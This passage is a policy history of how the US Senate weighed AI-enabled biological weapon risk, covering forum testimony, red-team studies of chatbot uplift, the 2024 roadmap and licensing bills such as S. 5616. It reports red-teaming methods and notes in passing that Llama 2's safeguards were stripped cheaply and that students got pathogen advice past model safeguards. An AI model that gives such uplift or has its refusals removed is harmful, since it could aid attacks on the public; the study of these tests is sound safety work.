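Much of the forum concerned other dangers. Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies the risks of AI that surpasses human abilities, wrote about people losing control of such systems. Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, argued that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to address the harms AI was already causing (Data & Society, 2023). Only two of the published statements are mainly about biology, one by Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and the other by Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California.

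### What Gryphon's tests found

Anthropic had published little about its biological red teaming in July. Casagrande, whose firm did this kind of testing for the company, supplied some of the missing details.

Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions that covered every stage of a biological attack. They asked each one at least ten times because an LLM's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly every time. A tester who had done postdoctoral research on a virus that could cause a pandemic found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with it at a postdoctoral level.

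The value of a model that is right "at least sometimes" depends on the user. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A virologist might recognize the correct answer, but a beginner might have no way to pick it out of ten answers, about eight of them wrong. Gryphon's results are therefore better evidence that the models could help trained scientists with the parts of an attack outside their specialty, a scenario Casagrande also described, than that they could guide a novice through the whole process.

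Casagrande's evidence about the trend was more worrying. Working with the developers, Gryphon tested versions that simulated the models from several months or a year earlier, on more than a dozen questions that it asked 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. He concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models that could "truly aid misuse" might exist a year later.

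Amodei had not offered this kind of comparison between generations of models, at least in public. But Casagrande gave no scores, so senators could not tell how fast the models were improving or how far they still had to go. Like Amodei, he assumed in his forecast for the following year that the improvement would continue.

### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

Ng thought that knowledge would not help an attacker much. Anyone can get sensible advice from ChatGPT on how to win an Olympic medal, he wrote, such as finding a good coach and training hard, but winning one remains very difficult. Most of the biologists he had consulted thought that making a biological weapon was hard even with AI.

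A week after the forum, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023) supported this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a job speeds up when one part of it does. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the remaining effort is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Even a tool that does 10 percent of the work instantly leaves 90 percent of the effort. Ng had seen no evidence that AI helped with more than some of the steps in an attack.

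The formula measures effort and assumes that the person could finish the job without the tool, which isn't true of someone stuck on one step. Ng's written statement contains a better method for that case, which is to list the steps, estimate the probability of completing each one, and multiply the probabilities. With five steps and even odds on each, the chance of success is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. A chatbot that made one step certain would double that to about 6 percent, even if the step was a small part of the work. If the odds of completing that step had been one in a hundred, the chatbot would have multiplied the overall chance by a hundred.

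Multiplying the probabilities can also support Ng's caution. If one of the remaining steps is almost impossible, the overall probability stays close to zero whatever the chatbot does. The result depends on the estimates, and Ng offered none for a biological attack. His only worked example was an AI takeover that ends in human extinction, where he multiplied three guesses to get a one in ten million chance over a century. He wanted Congress to fund agencies such as NIST and the Department of Energy to make these estimates properly, with help from the health and homeland security departments on biology.

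He also proposed an early warning sign. He expected AI to let drug companies develop many cures quickly and cheaply before it let a poorly funded terrorist group design a dangerous organism, because the companies have far more resources. This is plausible for new organisms. But medicines, unlike weapons, have to be safe and pass years of trials, so the cures could come too late to serve as a warning. They would also give no warning of someone using a chatbot to recreate a known virus.

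### Whether a chatbot adds to a web search

Titus, formerly the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology, accepted that chatbots could give an attacker useful information, as all the red-team assessments he had seen indicated. But when he asked the testers how much of that information was already on the internet, they could not tell him. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023), he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had yet made the comparison.

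In his statement for the same meeting, Casagrande described an experiment that RAND and Gryphon had already run. They asked teams of researchers with similar training to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams could use a frontier LLM and others only the internet. The teams with the LLM planned the operational side of the attack significantly better, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. This was apparently the experiment whose interim results Jeff Alstott had declined to discuss in September.

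The result fits neither side's case very well. It suggests that an LLM could add something to a web search, which is the evidence Titus had asked for. But Casagrande and Amodei were most worried about scientific knowledge that few people have, and there the experiment found no clear benefit. Casagrande said the models may have made too many errors to support a scientific plan with many steps, or the researchers may not have known how to use them well. Both problems could shrink with time. He also stressed that few teams had taken part, and a small study can miss a real difference as easily as find a false one. He said no study had been large enough to measure how much LLMs helped.

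Titus wanted the government to establish baselines before it acted broadly. He suggested measuring how much of an LLM's information is readily available online, how well AI can generate completely new genetic sequences, and whether AI-designed sequences get past DNA screening more easily than sequences designed by experts. Researchers could test the last question on a computer without making anything dangerous.

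He also wrote that it would be evidence of the risk if a model generated a pathogen with a trait never seen in nature and experiments confirmed the trait. This suggestion is harder to accept, because somebody would have to make the pathogen to get that evidence. A government that waited for it would not act until part of the harm it wanted to prevent had already happened.

He worried about both underreaction and overreaction, but wrote more about overreaction. If fear led to unnecessary limits on AI in biology, he wrote, people would die for lack of new drugs and go hungry because food production had stalled. He recommended "violet teaming", which adds economists, ethicists, doctors and others to the usual testers to consider the harm a restriction could do as well as the danger. It also means using the technology to counter the threat, for example by responding faster to an outbreak. Amodei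 later accepted part of the argument for waiting, writing that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so laws written that early ran a high risk of being ineffective.

### Whether to control models or materials

Yoshua Bengio thought governments should act without waiting for certainty. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he proposed that developers of very powerful models should have to show that the models are safe before fully training or releasing them, as drug companies must with new medicines. Regulators would have the power to stop a project and a "one-way off-switch" to shut down an unsafe system. Regulators, rather than a company's chief executive, would also decide whether the company could publish a powerful model. Bengio reported that removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost only a few hundred dollars.

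Under Bengio's proposal, regulators would choose which models to cover partly by the computing power used in training. Like Alstott's threshold, Bengio's could miss a specialized tool such as the one in his own biological example, an AI that can design a lethal and highly transmissible virus but struggles with other tasks.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also put the burden of proof on developers and listed biosecurity first among new risks. He cited the 2022 exercise in which drug-discovery software proposed toxic molecules, and an MIT study in which students easily got detailed advice on creating pathogens from LLMs despite their safeguards. He did not mention any comparison with a search engine. His examples of behavior that should get a system withdrawn were self-replication, leaking classified information and defamation, but not help with biological weapons,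 which he had mentioned in July.

The AI companies asked for less. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2023) described the company's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stricter safeguards for more dangerous models and bases its levels on the safety rules for biological laboratories. If the safeguards didn't keep up with the models, Anthropic would have to pause training. Kaplan suggested the policy as a possible prototype for regulation, but he did not repeat Amodei's request for a law to bar models that failed a test. He mentioned biological weapons once, as an example of misuse, and wrote twice that existing systems were not "an imminent concern".

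OpenAI's representative, Aleksander Mądry, led a new team that tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with persuasion, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he wrote that he wanted measurements to replace hypothetical scenarios in discussions of catastrophic risk, but he gave no measurements for biology.

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed limits on open models. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023), he argued that openness makes software safer because thousands of people can look for and fix flaws. He did not discuss biology, where the argument is weaker because volunteers cannot remove dangerous knowledge from every copy of a model. He also claimed that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, but Kaplan,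 in his statement for the same forum, called reverse-engineering these models "a very difficult problem".

Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fears of "God-like AI" with earlier fears that a particle accelerator would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. She proposed an institute to detect AGI if anyone built it. She mentioned the design of new pathogens only as one hypothetical misuse of God-like AI. But Gryphon's findings came from ordinary chatbots, so an institute that watched only for AGI could miss the danger that Casagrande described.

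Ng opposed any rules for AI models and wanted to regulate their applications instead. He argued that judging AI by its size is like judging electric motors by their horsepower, when a weak motor can run the machinery in a weapons laboratory as well as a strong one. This is a fair criticism of a threshold based on computing power, but it is less persuasive about chatbots, because a public chatbot is already an application.

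However, Ng and Titus both favored controls on materials. Titus saw good reason to strengthen screening at DNA synthesis companies. In a later article, Ng wrote that it was important to consider requiring companies that make biological organisms to check their customers more rigorously. He also thought there would be a case for keeping classified or otherwise hard-to-get knowledge out of models' training data if models turned out to reveal it. As at the September hearing, some people who doubted that chatbots had changed much still supported screening.

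### The national security forum

The ninth and last forum, on national security, took place later the same day. Miller's list of the issues discussed includes competition with China, military purchasing, the war in Ukraine, recruitment and security clearances, but not CBRN weapons. Schumer first asked Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about keeping the country's military advantage.

Most of the 21 participants came from technology and defense companies or had worked in the military. The group also included Gregory Allen, who had told Hassan's subcommittee about the danger of pathogens that are not on any federal list, and Charles McMillan, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Either could have mentioned the subject in passing without it appearing on Miller's list.

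Markey, Hickenlooper and Cassidy attended at least part of this forum. All three had sponsored bills that summer on AI and biology, DNA screening or pandemic preparedness. Miller lists none of them at that morning's session, where Casagrande and Titus had presented the evidence and doubts most relevant to those bills.

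## What the May 2024 Senate roadmap asked committees to do

On 15 May 2024, Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, the four who had hosted the forums, published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They acknowledged that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons. They proposed spending money on the problem and considering two commissions' recommendations, but did not ask any committee to write a law about it.

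The roadmap was nonbinding. It was not a bill, so committees did not amend it and neither chamber voted on it. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who took part in the first forum, called it "a guidance document" in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). It still carried some weight because Schumer, who helped write it, was majority leader and had a large say in which bills reached the Senate floor. A committee chair who took up one of his suggestions could therefore hope for a vote.

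### The passages on biology

Six passages concern biotechnology or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, counting one about the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Who would act | What the senators wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology, as one of four examples of applied science | Senate Appropriations Committee, with other committees | Emergency money for non-defense research |
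| Testbeds and tools for evaluating AI models at the National Nuclear Security Administration | Congress, in any emergency spending on AI | Defense money, no amount given |
| Assessing and reducing AI-enhanced CBRN threats | Congress, to fund the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy and other agencies | Defense money, no amount given |
| Better chemical and biological synthesis using AI, with safeguards against dangerous products | Congress, no agency named | Defense money, no amount given |
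| AI and biological weapons | "Relevant committees" | Consideration of two commissions' recommendations |
| Export controls on biotechnology and other critical technologies | "Relevant committees", overseeing the Commerce Department's export control bureau | Active management, and a study of whether the bureau needs new powers |

On biological weapons, the roadmap encouraged committees only to "consider" recommendations, which they could do without holding a hearing. In the same chapter, it encouraged them to "develop legislation" on the use of AI in cyber operations and on tracking the flow of fentanyl.

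The senators supported no existing bill in the six passages. Elsewhere they named six pending bills, on subjects including shared computing power for researchers and small-business loans for software. They did not mention Markey and Budd's bills, any of the DNA screening bills, or S. 2333, the pandemic preparedness bill that contained the AI study. Endorsing all of S. 2333 would have meant taking a position on drug shortages and prices, but they could have endorsed only the study, just as they endorsed only one section of a bill on AI in finance.

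The roadmap moves the subject from public health to defense. Markey and Budd had given the work to the health department, but the roadmap assigns CBRN threats to three security departments and "other relevant agencies". It mentions the health department by name only in connection with AI products for health care.

The roadmap also sought to stop "adversaries" from acquiring what they would need for "an AI-enhanced bioweapon program", which suggests a hostile government or a well-organized group. That is closer to Matheny's concern about China than to Amodei's forecast that many more people would gain the ability to attack. Export controls might hinder a foreign program, but they would do little to stop someone in the United States from using a chatbot to help plan an attack.

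The synthesis passage comes closest to addressing DNA screening but does not mention it. Its safeguards could include checks on orders and customers, but they could equally be research on detecting dangerous sequences. In the same sentence, the senators supported making AI-assisted synthesis more capable, which could help drug makers but also attackers if the safeguards did not improve as quickly.

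### A small part of a large spending plan

Richards (2024), then at the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in the roadmap. Its paragraph on biological weapons is three sentences long, about as long as the one on using AI to manage space debris. Two of the 12 defense spending priorities concern CBRN threats or synthesis, or three if the nuclear agency's testbeds are included.

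The largest proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year. The figure came from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. According to Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, the commission estimated that agencies had spent about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 and proposed doubling that every year for five years, which gives $32 billion. Actual spending was about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023. The senators were therefore asking for more than a tenfold increase while legal caps limited the budget, so they wanted emergency appropriations.

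Almost nothing in the $32 billion was expressly for biosecurity. It would have covered biotechnology research and more money for the AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing AI. The institute could have examined biological risks, but the senators did not say it should. The items on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats were on the separate defense list. Ambrose reported that Schumer expected defense spending to be "probably about as large as the non-defense", but neither Schumer nor the roadmap specified how much would go to biological threats.

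Two broader recommendations could have done more about biological risk than the six passages, because they concerned the models themselves. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed industry standards. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release. Neither went as far as the mandatory tests Amodei had requested.

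### What the forums contributed

The spending figure is the one most clearly linked to the forums. The senators wrote in their summary of the second forum, on innovation, that everyone present had agreed funding should at least match the commission's levels of $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026.

There is no comparable record for biology. The roadmap's appendix summarizes all nine forums without mentioning biological weapons or CBRN threats, even though participants had raised the subject at the first and the eighth. According to the summary of the eighth, participants agreed on the need for "standard baselines for risk assessment". Titus had asked for baselines in his statement, so this phrase may reflect the discussion about biology, but it applies to every kind of AI risk.

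The passage on biological weapons refers to the AI commission and to NSCEB, the biotechnology commission, but not to anyone at the forums. NSCEB had a direct connection to the roadmap because Young chaired it. Titus was also a commissioner, according to NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024). The published documents do not show whether Titus influenced the passage through the forum or the commission, or whether Young added it on his own.

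### Praise, and complaints about vagueness

Business groups welcomed the roadmap. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, praised its focus on innovation, and IBM's chief executive promised to help carry it out. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a tech-industry coalition, was glad to find no "AI scaremongering" and no call for a single federal AI agency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also praised the range of subjects, from present harms to emerging threats, but its director, Gastfriend, wanted legislation to follow (*Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, 2024).

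*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from civil-society groups, most of them critical. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. Janet Haven, who had taken part in the eighth forum, complained of "a warmed-over white paper" that told Congress to consider and explore things. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that the word "bias" appears only three times in the roadmap, twice in the appendix. The word "bioweapon" appears only twice, in consecutive sentences.

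Haven's complaint fits the passage on biological weapons well, but none of the responses Miller and Hendrix collected, including hers, mentioned such weapons. Most of the people quoted wanted firm rules on discrimination, privacy and jobs. They agreed with the safety groups that the roadmap was vague, but a bill that satisfied one group could easily have left out what the other wanted.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the charge of industry influence. Roll Call cited OpenSecrets figures showing that the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023. These included the real-estate company Zillow and AARP, which represents older Americans, so the figures do not measure the influence of AI developers in particular. On biology, the senators asked less of the companies than Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had, though that may have suited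 other developers.

Safety groups objected to the lack of binding rules. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for federal powers to deal with dangerous AI, had already published a model bill. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) that a year of listening had not produced any draft legislation. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute and had spoken at the second forum, applauded the senators for recognizing the risks of powerful AI but called for regulation as soon as possible in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024).

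A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) raised the more basic problem that the senators had left the bills to the committees, even though they had formed their group partly because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. Biological threats could concern the committees on health, defense, homeland security, commerce or intelligence, so by writing "relevant committees", the senators gave no chair clear responsibility for them.

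The institute also proposed that such bills require developers to test their most powerful models, and any others that might pose a CBRN threat, in a secure government facility before release. The bills would ban training general-purpose models on the most dangerous biological research and restrict the use of that research in specialized models. The institute acknowledged that models had not yet significantly increased anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack, but it expected that ability to grow. It also recommended investing in protective equipment and new medicines.

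Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, thought the senators had already gone too far. He liked their plans for training workers but objected to provisions based on "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He cited new export controls and a proposal to consider classifying very powerful AI systems, much as the government classifies nuclear weapons information. The roadmap referred to "potential doomsday scenarios" in its introduction and to existential risks in its appendix, although Roll Call reported that it did not mention extinction risks. It recommended no specific measure against these risks.

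In one of the more favorable assessments, Melissa Hopkins, a policy advisor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the senators' preference for regulating models by their capabilities (Frazier, 2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*). She thought this would burden ordinary research less than a rule based on computing power. Like Altman's threshold, a capability-based rule depends on reliable tests, and the senators suggested that committees look for substitute measures until such tests existed. Hopkins wished the senators had proposed clearer liability for developers of models with certain biological abilities, including some legal protection for those who acted responsibly.

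### Why the senators left the bills to committees

Schumer answered his critics by saying that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. The committees had the staff and the formal power to write bills, and a detailed proposal from four senators might have antagonized the chairs whose help it needed. Schumer hoped the committees would produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of the year.

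Young was less hopeful. When he was asked at an AI exhibition in Washington the week before the release whether Congress would pass a big bill to regulate AI, he answered, "Not in the really near term," The Washington Times (2024) reported. The 118th Congress had less than eight months left, with an election in November. In *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap*, the law firm Steptoe expected that members would not attach major AI provisions to must-pass bills, for fear of sinking the bills. The defense authorization act seemed the most likely vehicle for smaller provisions.

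### What became of the biosecurity items by January 2025

The clearest follow-up came in that act, which became law on 23 December 2024. According to the National Law Review, several of its provisions came from proposals the biotechnology commission made in May, the same month as the roadmap. These provisions require the Defense Department to publish a biotechnology plan every year and to set up a "sandbox", a secure setting where government and industry can develop uses of AI in biotechnology. According to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions*, intelligence agencies must assess China's biotechnology and write a strategy for identifying biotechnology threats.

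Congress thus adopted some of the proposals that the roadmap recommended committees consider, but the roadmap may not have been the reason. The sandbox was already in a draft of the defense bill by 25 May, ten days after the roadmap appeared, and the commission, chaired by Young, was promoting its own proposals.

The sandbox also changed before it was enacted. The Future of Life Institute described the May draft as a plan for a secure place to test AI models trained on biological data, and wanted Congress to make such testing mandatory for models that posed a CBRN threat. The enacted version, summarized in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236* (2024), is a pilot program for developing AI applications in biotechnology that serve national security. Participants might learn about the risks, but the program does not require developers to submit models for testing.

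Congress did less to assess and reduce CBRN threats than the senators had proposed. The defense act calls for reviews of the military's readiness for biological threats, and the reviews must identify how the Defense Department deals with attacks that involve "emerging artificial intelligence", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1069 ("Biodefense posture reviews")*. These reviews concern the military's defenses, so they need not measure how much AI helps an attacker. The 2025 intelligence authorization bill directed the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center to share information about biological threats with other agencies, GeneOnline reported.

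The safeguards on DNA synthesis fared worst, since the screening bills all lapsed in January. According to the National Law Review, negotiators also left many AI bills out of the defense act, including the CREATE AI Act, which would have set up the shared research computing that the roadmap endorsed by name.

The defense act also could not supply the emergency money the senators wanted, because it authorizes spending but does not appropriate money. NSCEB listed an additional $5 million for the sandbox among its recommendations in a later defense bill.

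## Proposals to license or test the most powerful models

The roadmap asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before a model's release. Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed licensing AI companies, and Senators Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed federal oversight of a few very large models, limited to risks from weapons and cyberattacks. Romney's group turned its proposal into a bill 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. Unlike the bills for studies and strategies, both plans would have put duties on AI developers and let the government stop a release.

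### A license for AI companies

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework in early September 2023, about six weeks after Amodei had asked their subcommittee for mandatory tests. The five-paragraph outline, archived as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general share in enforcement.

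The framework would also let private citizens sue when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognize, and companies could not use Section 230 as a defense. Export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose essential information about their models' training data, accuracy and safety.

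The framework does not mention biological weapons. Its national security paragraph deals with exports, and the framework singles out sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and election interference for prohibition. Blumenthal had raised biology twice at the July hearing, but Hawley had not raised it, and the framework had to suit both. The oversight body could have decided whether to include biology in the required testing.

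The framework would have covered models that already existed, an advantage over Alstott's proposed threshold of 10^26 operations. However, a license would have depended on a company's programs, not on its test results. A company that tested a model carefully, learned that it could help someone make a pathogen and released it anyway might have kept its license. Murdick's center at Georgetown, CSET, commented that key elements would have to be defined before AI firms could be licensed properly. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill on advanced AI that he and Hawley introduced two years later contained no licensing requirement.

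### A framework for weapons and cyberattacks only

Romney was the senior Republican at the September 2023 hearing where Alstott testified. On 16 April 2024, he and his three colleagues cited that hearing in a letter to Schumer's working group. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) reproduces the letter. The senators did not dispute that AI might spread disinformation or put people out of work, but they wanted any broad law to address biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons too.

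The senators conceded that a dedicated person, particularly an expert, could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it for people without expertise. The evidence that AI tools gave novices this uplift was weak. In the small experiment that Casagrande had described to senators in December, access to an LLM did not significantly improve the scientific side of the teams' plans, and the teams were made up of researchers rather than novices.

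AGORA's two-page *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Anyone who sold or rented out large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and vet customers, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the government before they started training, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, and protect their models from theft.

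A developer would need a license before release. The government could consider only whether the safeguards against those four dangers were good enough, so it could not refuse a license over bias or copyright. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or a restricted public release.

The senators left open who would do all this and listed four options:

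- a new body drawn from several agencies, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks
- the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST and the export control bureau
- the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
- a new agency

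The list did not include the health department, which Markey and Budd had chosen, though biosecurity specialists from other agencies could have joined the staff of whichever body was selected.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose chief executive had taken part in the eighth forum, welcomed the plan but thought it too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to cover AI systems that people cannot control, which could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The senators had invited comments until 17 May, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. They had addressed their letter to Schumer's group, which published its roadmap two days before that deadline.

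### From a license to a veto

The four senators, now joined by Hassan, introduced their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), on 19 December 2024. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by an under secretary confirmed by the Senate. The office's staff would have had to include experts in biotechnology. The bill authorized $50 million for the office and added radiological weapons to the list of dangers.

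The bill's most important change was to drop the license. Under the framework, a developer could not release a model until the government approved it. Under S. 5616, the developer would evaluate its own model with a test designed by Commerce, send in the results and give notice of its planned release. The under secretary could then review the model and prohibit its release, but would not have to do either. In Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" and promised a "presumption of approval". The bill does not contain the phrase "presumption of approval", but its design has much the same effect, because the developer could release the model if the office did nothing.

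The bill also dropped the tiers and the duty to notify the government before training. The under secretary could prohibit or allow a release, but the bill did not provide for approving a model for vetted customers only.

S. 5616 was better than the framework in one respect that is important for biology, because it would have required Commerce to establish a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered model. The test would then have assessed how much the new model raised the risk above that baseline. This is close to the definition of uplift, which neither Markey and Budd's bills nor the study in the pandemic bill required anyone to measure.

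The baseline excludes only models above the threshold, so it could include help from smaller ones. Suppose that 5 in 100 beginners can complete a laboratory step with a search engine, 7 in 100 with a small open-weight model, and 8 in 100 with a new model that the bill covers. The new model adds 3 percentage points over the search engine but only 1 over the small model. The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to block the new model, since people would still have the small model if it were blocked. But a series of models could each pass with a small increase, and the total increase could become large.

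S. 5616 would have given the Commerce Department a year from enactment to design the test and write the rules. If the President had signed the bill on the last day of the 118th Congress, both would have been due in January 2026, about halfway through the period in which Amodei expected the danger to arrive. But the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action after the bill's introduction.

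### One model under three schemes

Suppose an American company wants to train a chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. It builds a data center that can perform up to 10^20 operations a second, the capacity at which S. 5616 would have required the owner to report it. The data center would need about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Training would take 23 days at full speed. Real training runs are much slower than that, and at 40 percent of full speed, training would take 58 days.

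The company then tests beginners on the laboratory step just described and finds that 8 in 100 succeed using the chatbot, compared with 5 in 100 using a search engine. It trains the chatbot to refuse dangerous questions, and the chatbot does so most of the time. The company plans to offer the chatbot online now and publish the parameters a year later.

| Stage | Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Romney's group, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
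|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | No check on a domestic buyer | Seller vets the company and reports the purchase | No check on a domestic buyer, but the company reports its data center |
| Training | Company registers and maintains its risk programs | Company gives notice first and builds in safeguards | Company follows federal standards for red teaming and cybersecurity |
| Before release | Company tests the model, and the regulator may audit the company | Company undergoes an evaluation and needs a license | Company runs the federal test, and Commerce may take 90 days to review the result |
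| Who could stop it | The oversight body | The oversight body | The under secretary, though the Secretary of Commerce could reverse the decision |
| On what ground | The company does not meet the licensing conditions | Safeguards against the four dangers are insufficient | The model poses insufficiently mitigated CBRN or cyber risks to national security |

Under Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, the test result alone might not have stopped the chatbot, because the company had done the required testing. Victims of an attack could have sued afterwards, but they would have struggled to prove that this model had helped.

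The proposal from Romney's group would have given the government the most options. The oversight body could have refused a license, or allowed the online version but barred publication of the parameters. Its decision would have depended on how many beginners still succeeded once the chatbot refused most dangerous questions.

Under S. 5616, Commerce would have seen the 3 extra points if the baseline was a search engine, but the bill does not specify how large an increase is too large, so the office would have had to set that limit in its scoring guide. If the office let the 90 days pass, the company could have gone ahead. The bill doesn't clearly require the company to wait the 90 days, although Commerce could have imposed a waiting period by regulation. Publishing the parameters a year later would probably have required a new notice, since the bill counts open release as deployment.

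A company that defied a prohibition would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released the model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. But S. 5616 lacks the procedure Stuart Russell had wanted for withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, and it gives the office no power to stop training. Neither the office nor the licensing body in Romney's framework could have acted on the chatbot if the company had trained it with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

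### What the threshold would miss

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. A computing threshold is practical because a company knows before training whether the rules will apply. Models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable in general. But their ability to help with a biological attack also depends on other things, including their training data.

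Better algorithms would also have weakened the threshold over time. Amodei had estimated that training became about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that required 10^26 operations at first would require half as many a year later and 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. A model just large enough to be covered in 2024 would therefore have had an equally capable but uncovered successor by 2025. The threshold would have continued to cover the newest and largest models, but help that is sufficient for a biological attack remains sufficient after better models appear.

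The threshold in S. 5616, like Alstott's, would have missed most biological design tools. The bill covered models designed to produce outputs relating to biology, but only above 10^26 operations. Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Romney's group did not include this lower threshold in the framework or the bill.

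S. 5616 would have required Commerce to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do as well as their size. This was sensible, but Congress would have had to pass another law to adopt each recommendation. Letting Commerce change the definition itself would have been faster, though members who distrusted regulators would have been less likely to accept that.

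### Small developers, open models and unproven tests

The bill could have affected small companies, even though only the richest developers could build a model above its threshold. It defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. If a large company published a model above the threshold, a start-up that adapted it for a purpose such as legal research and sold the result could have faced the same evaluation requirement as the large company. Yet the sponsors had insisted in their letter that new requirements must not "bar new entrants", and the bill repeated this aim. A committee could have exempted minor changes, but it would still have needed to cover a small group that adapted an open model to virology, which Anthropic had warned about in 2023.

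Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have been harder on small firms because it had no size limit. A start-up selling facial recognition would have had to register even though it posed no biological risk.

The tiered licenses were the best reply to people who feared that regulation would end open release. Developers could have published models that the government judged safe enough, and the government could have limited riskier ones to supervised use. S. 5616 dropped this compromise, but it did allow the federal test to examine a model's training data and parameters. This matters for open models because leaving dangerous data out of training is a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, which users can easily undo, as Bengio had pointed out.

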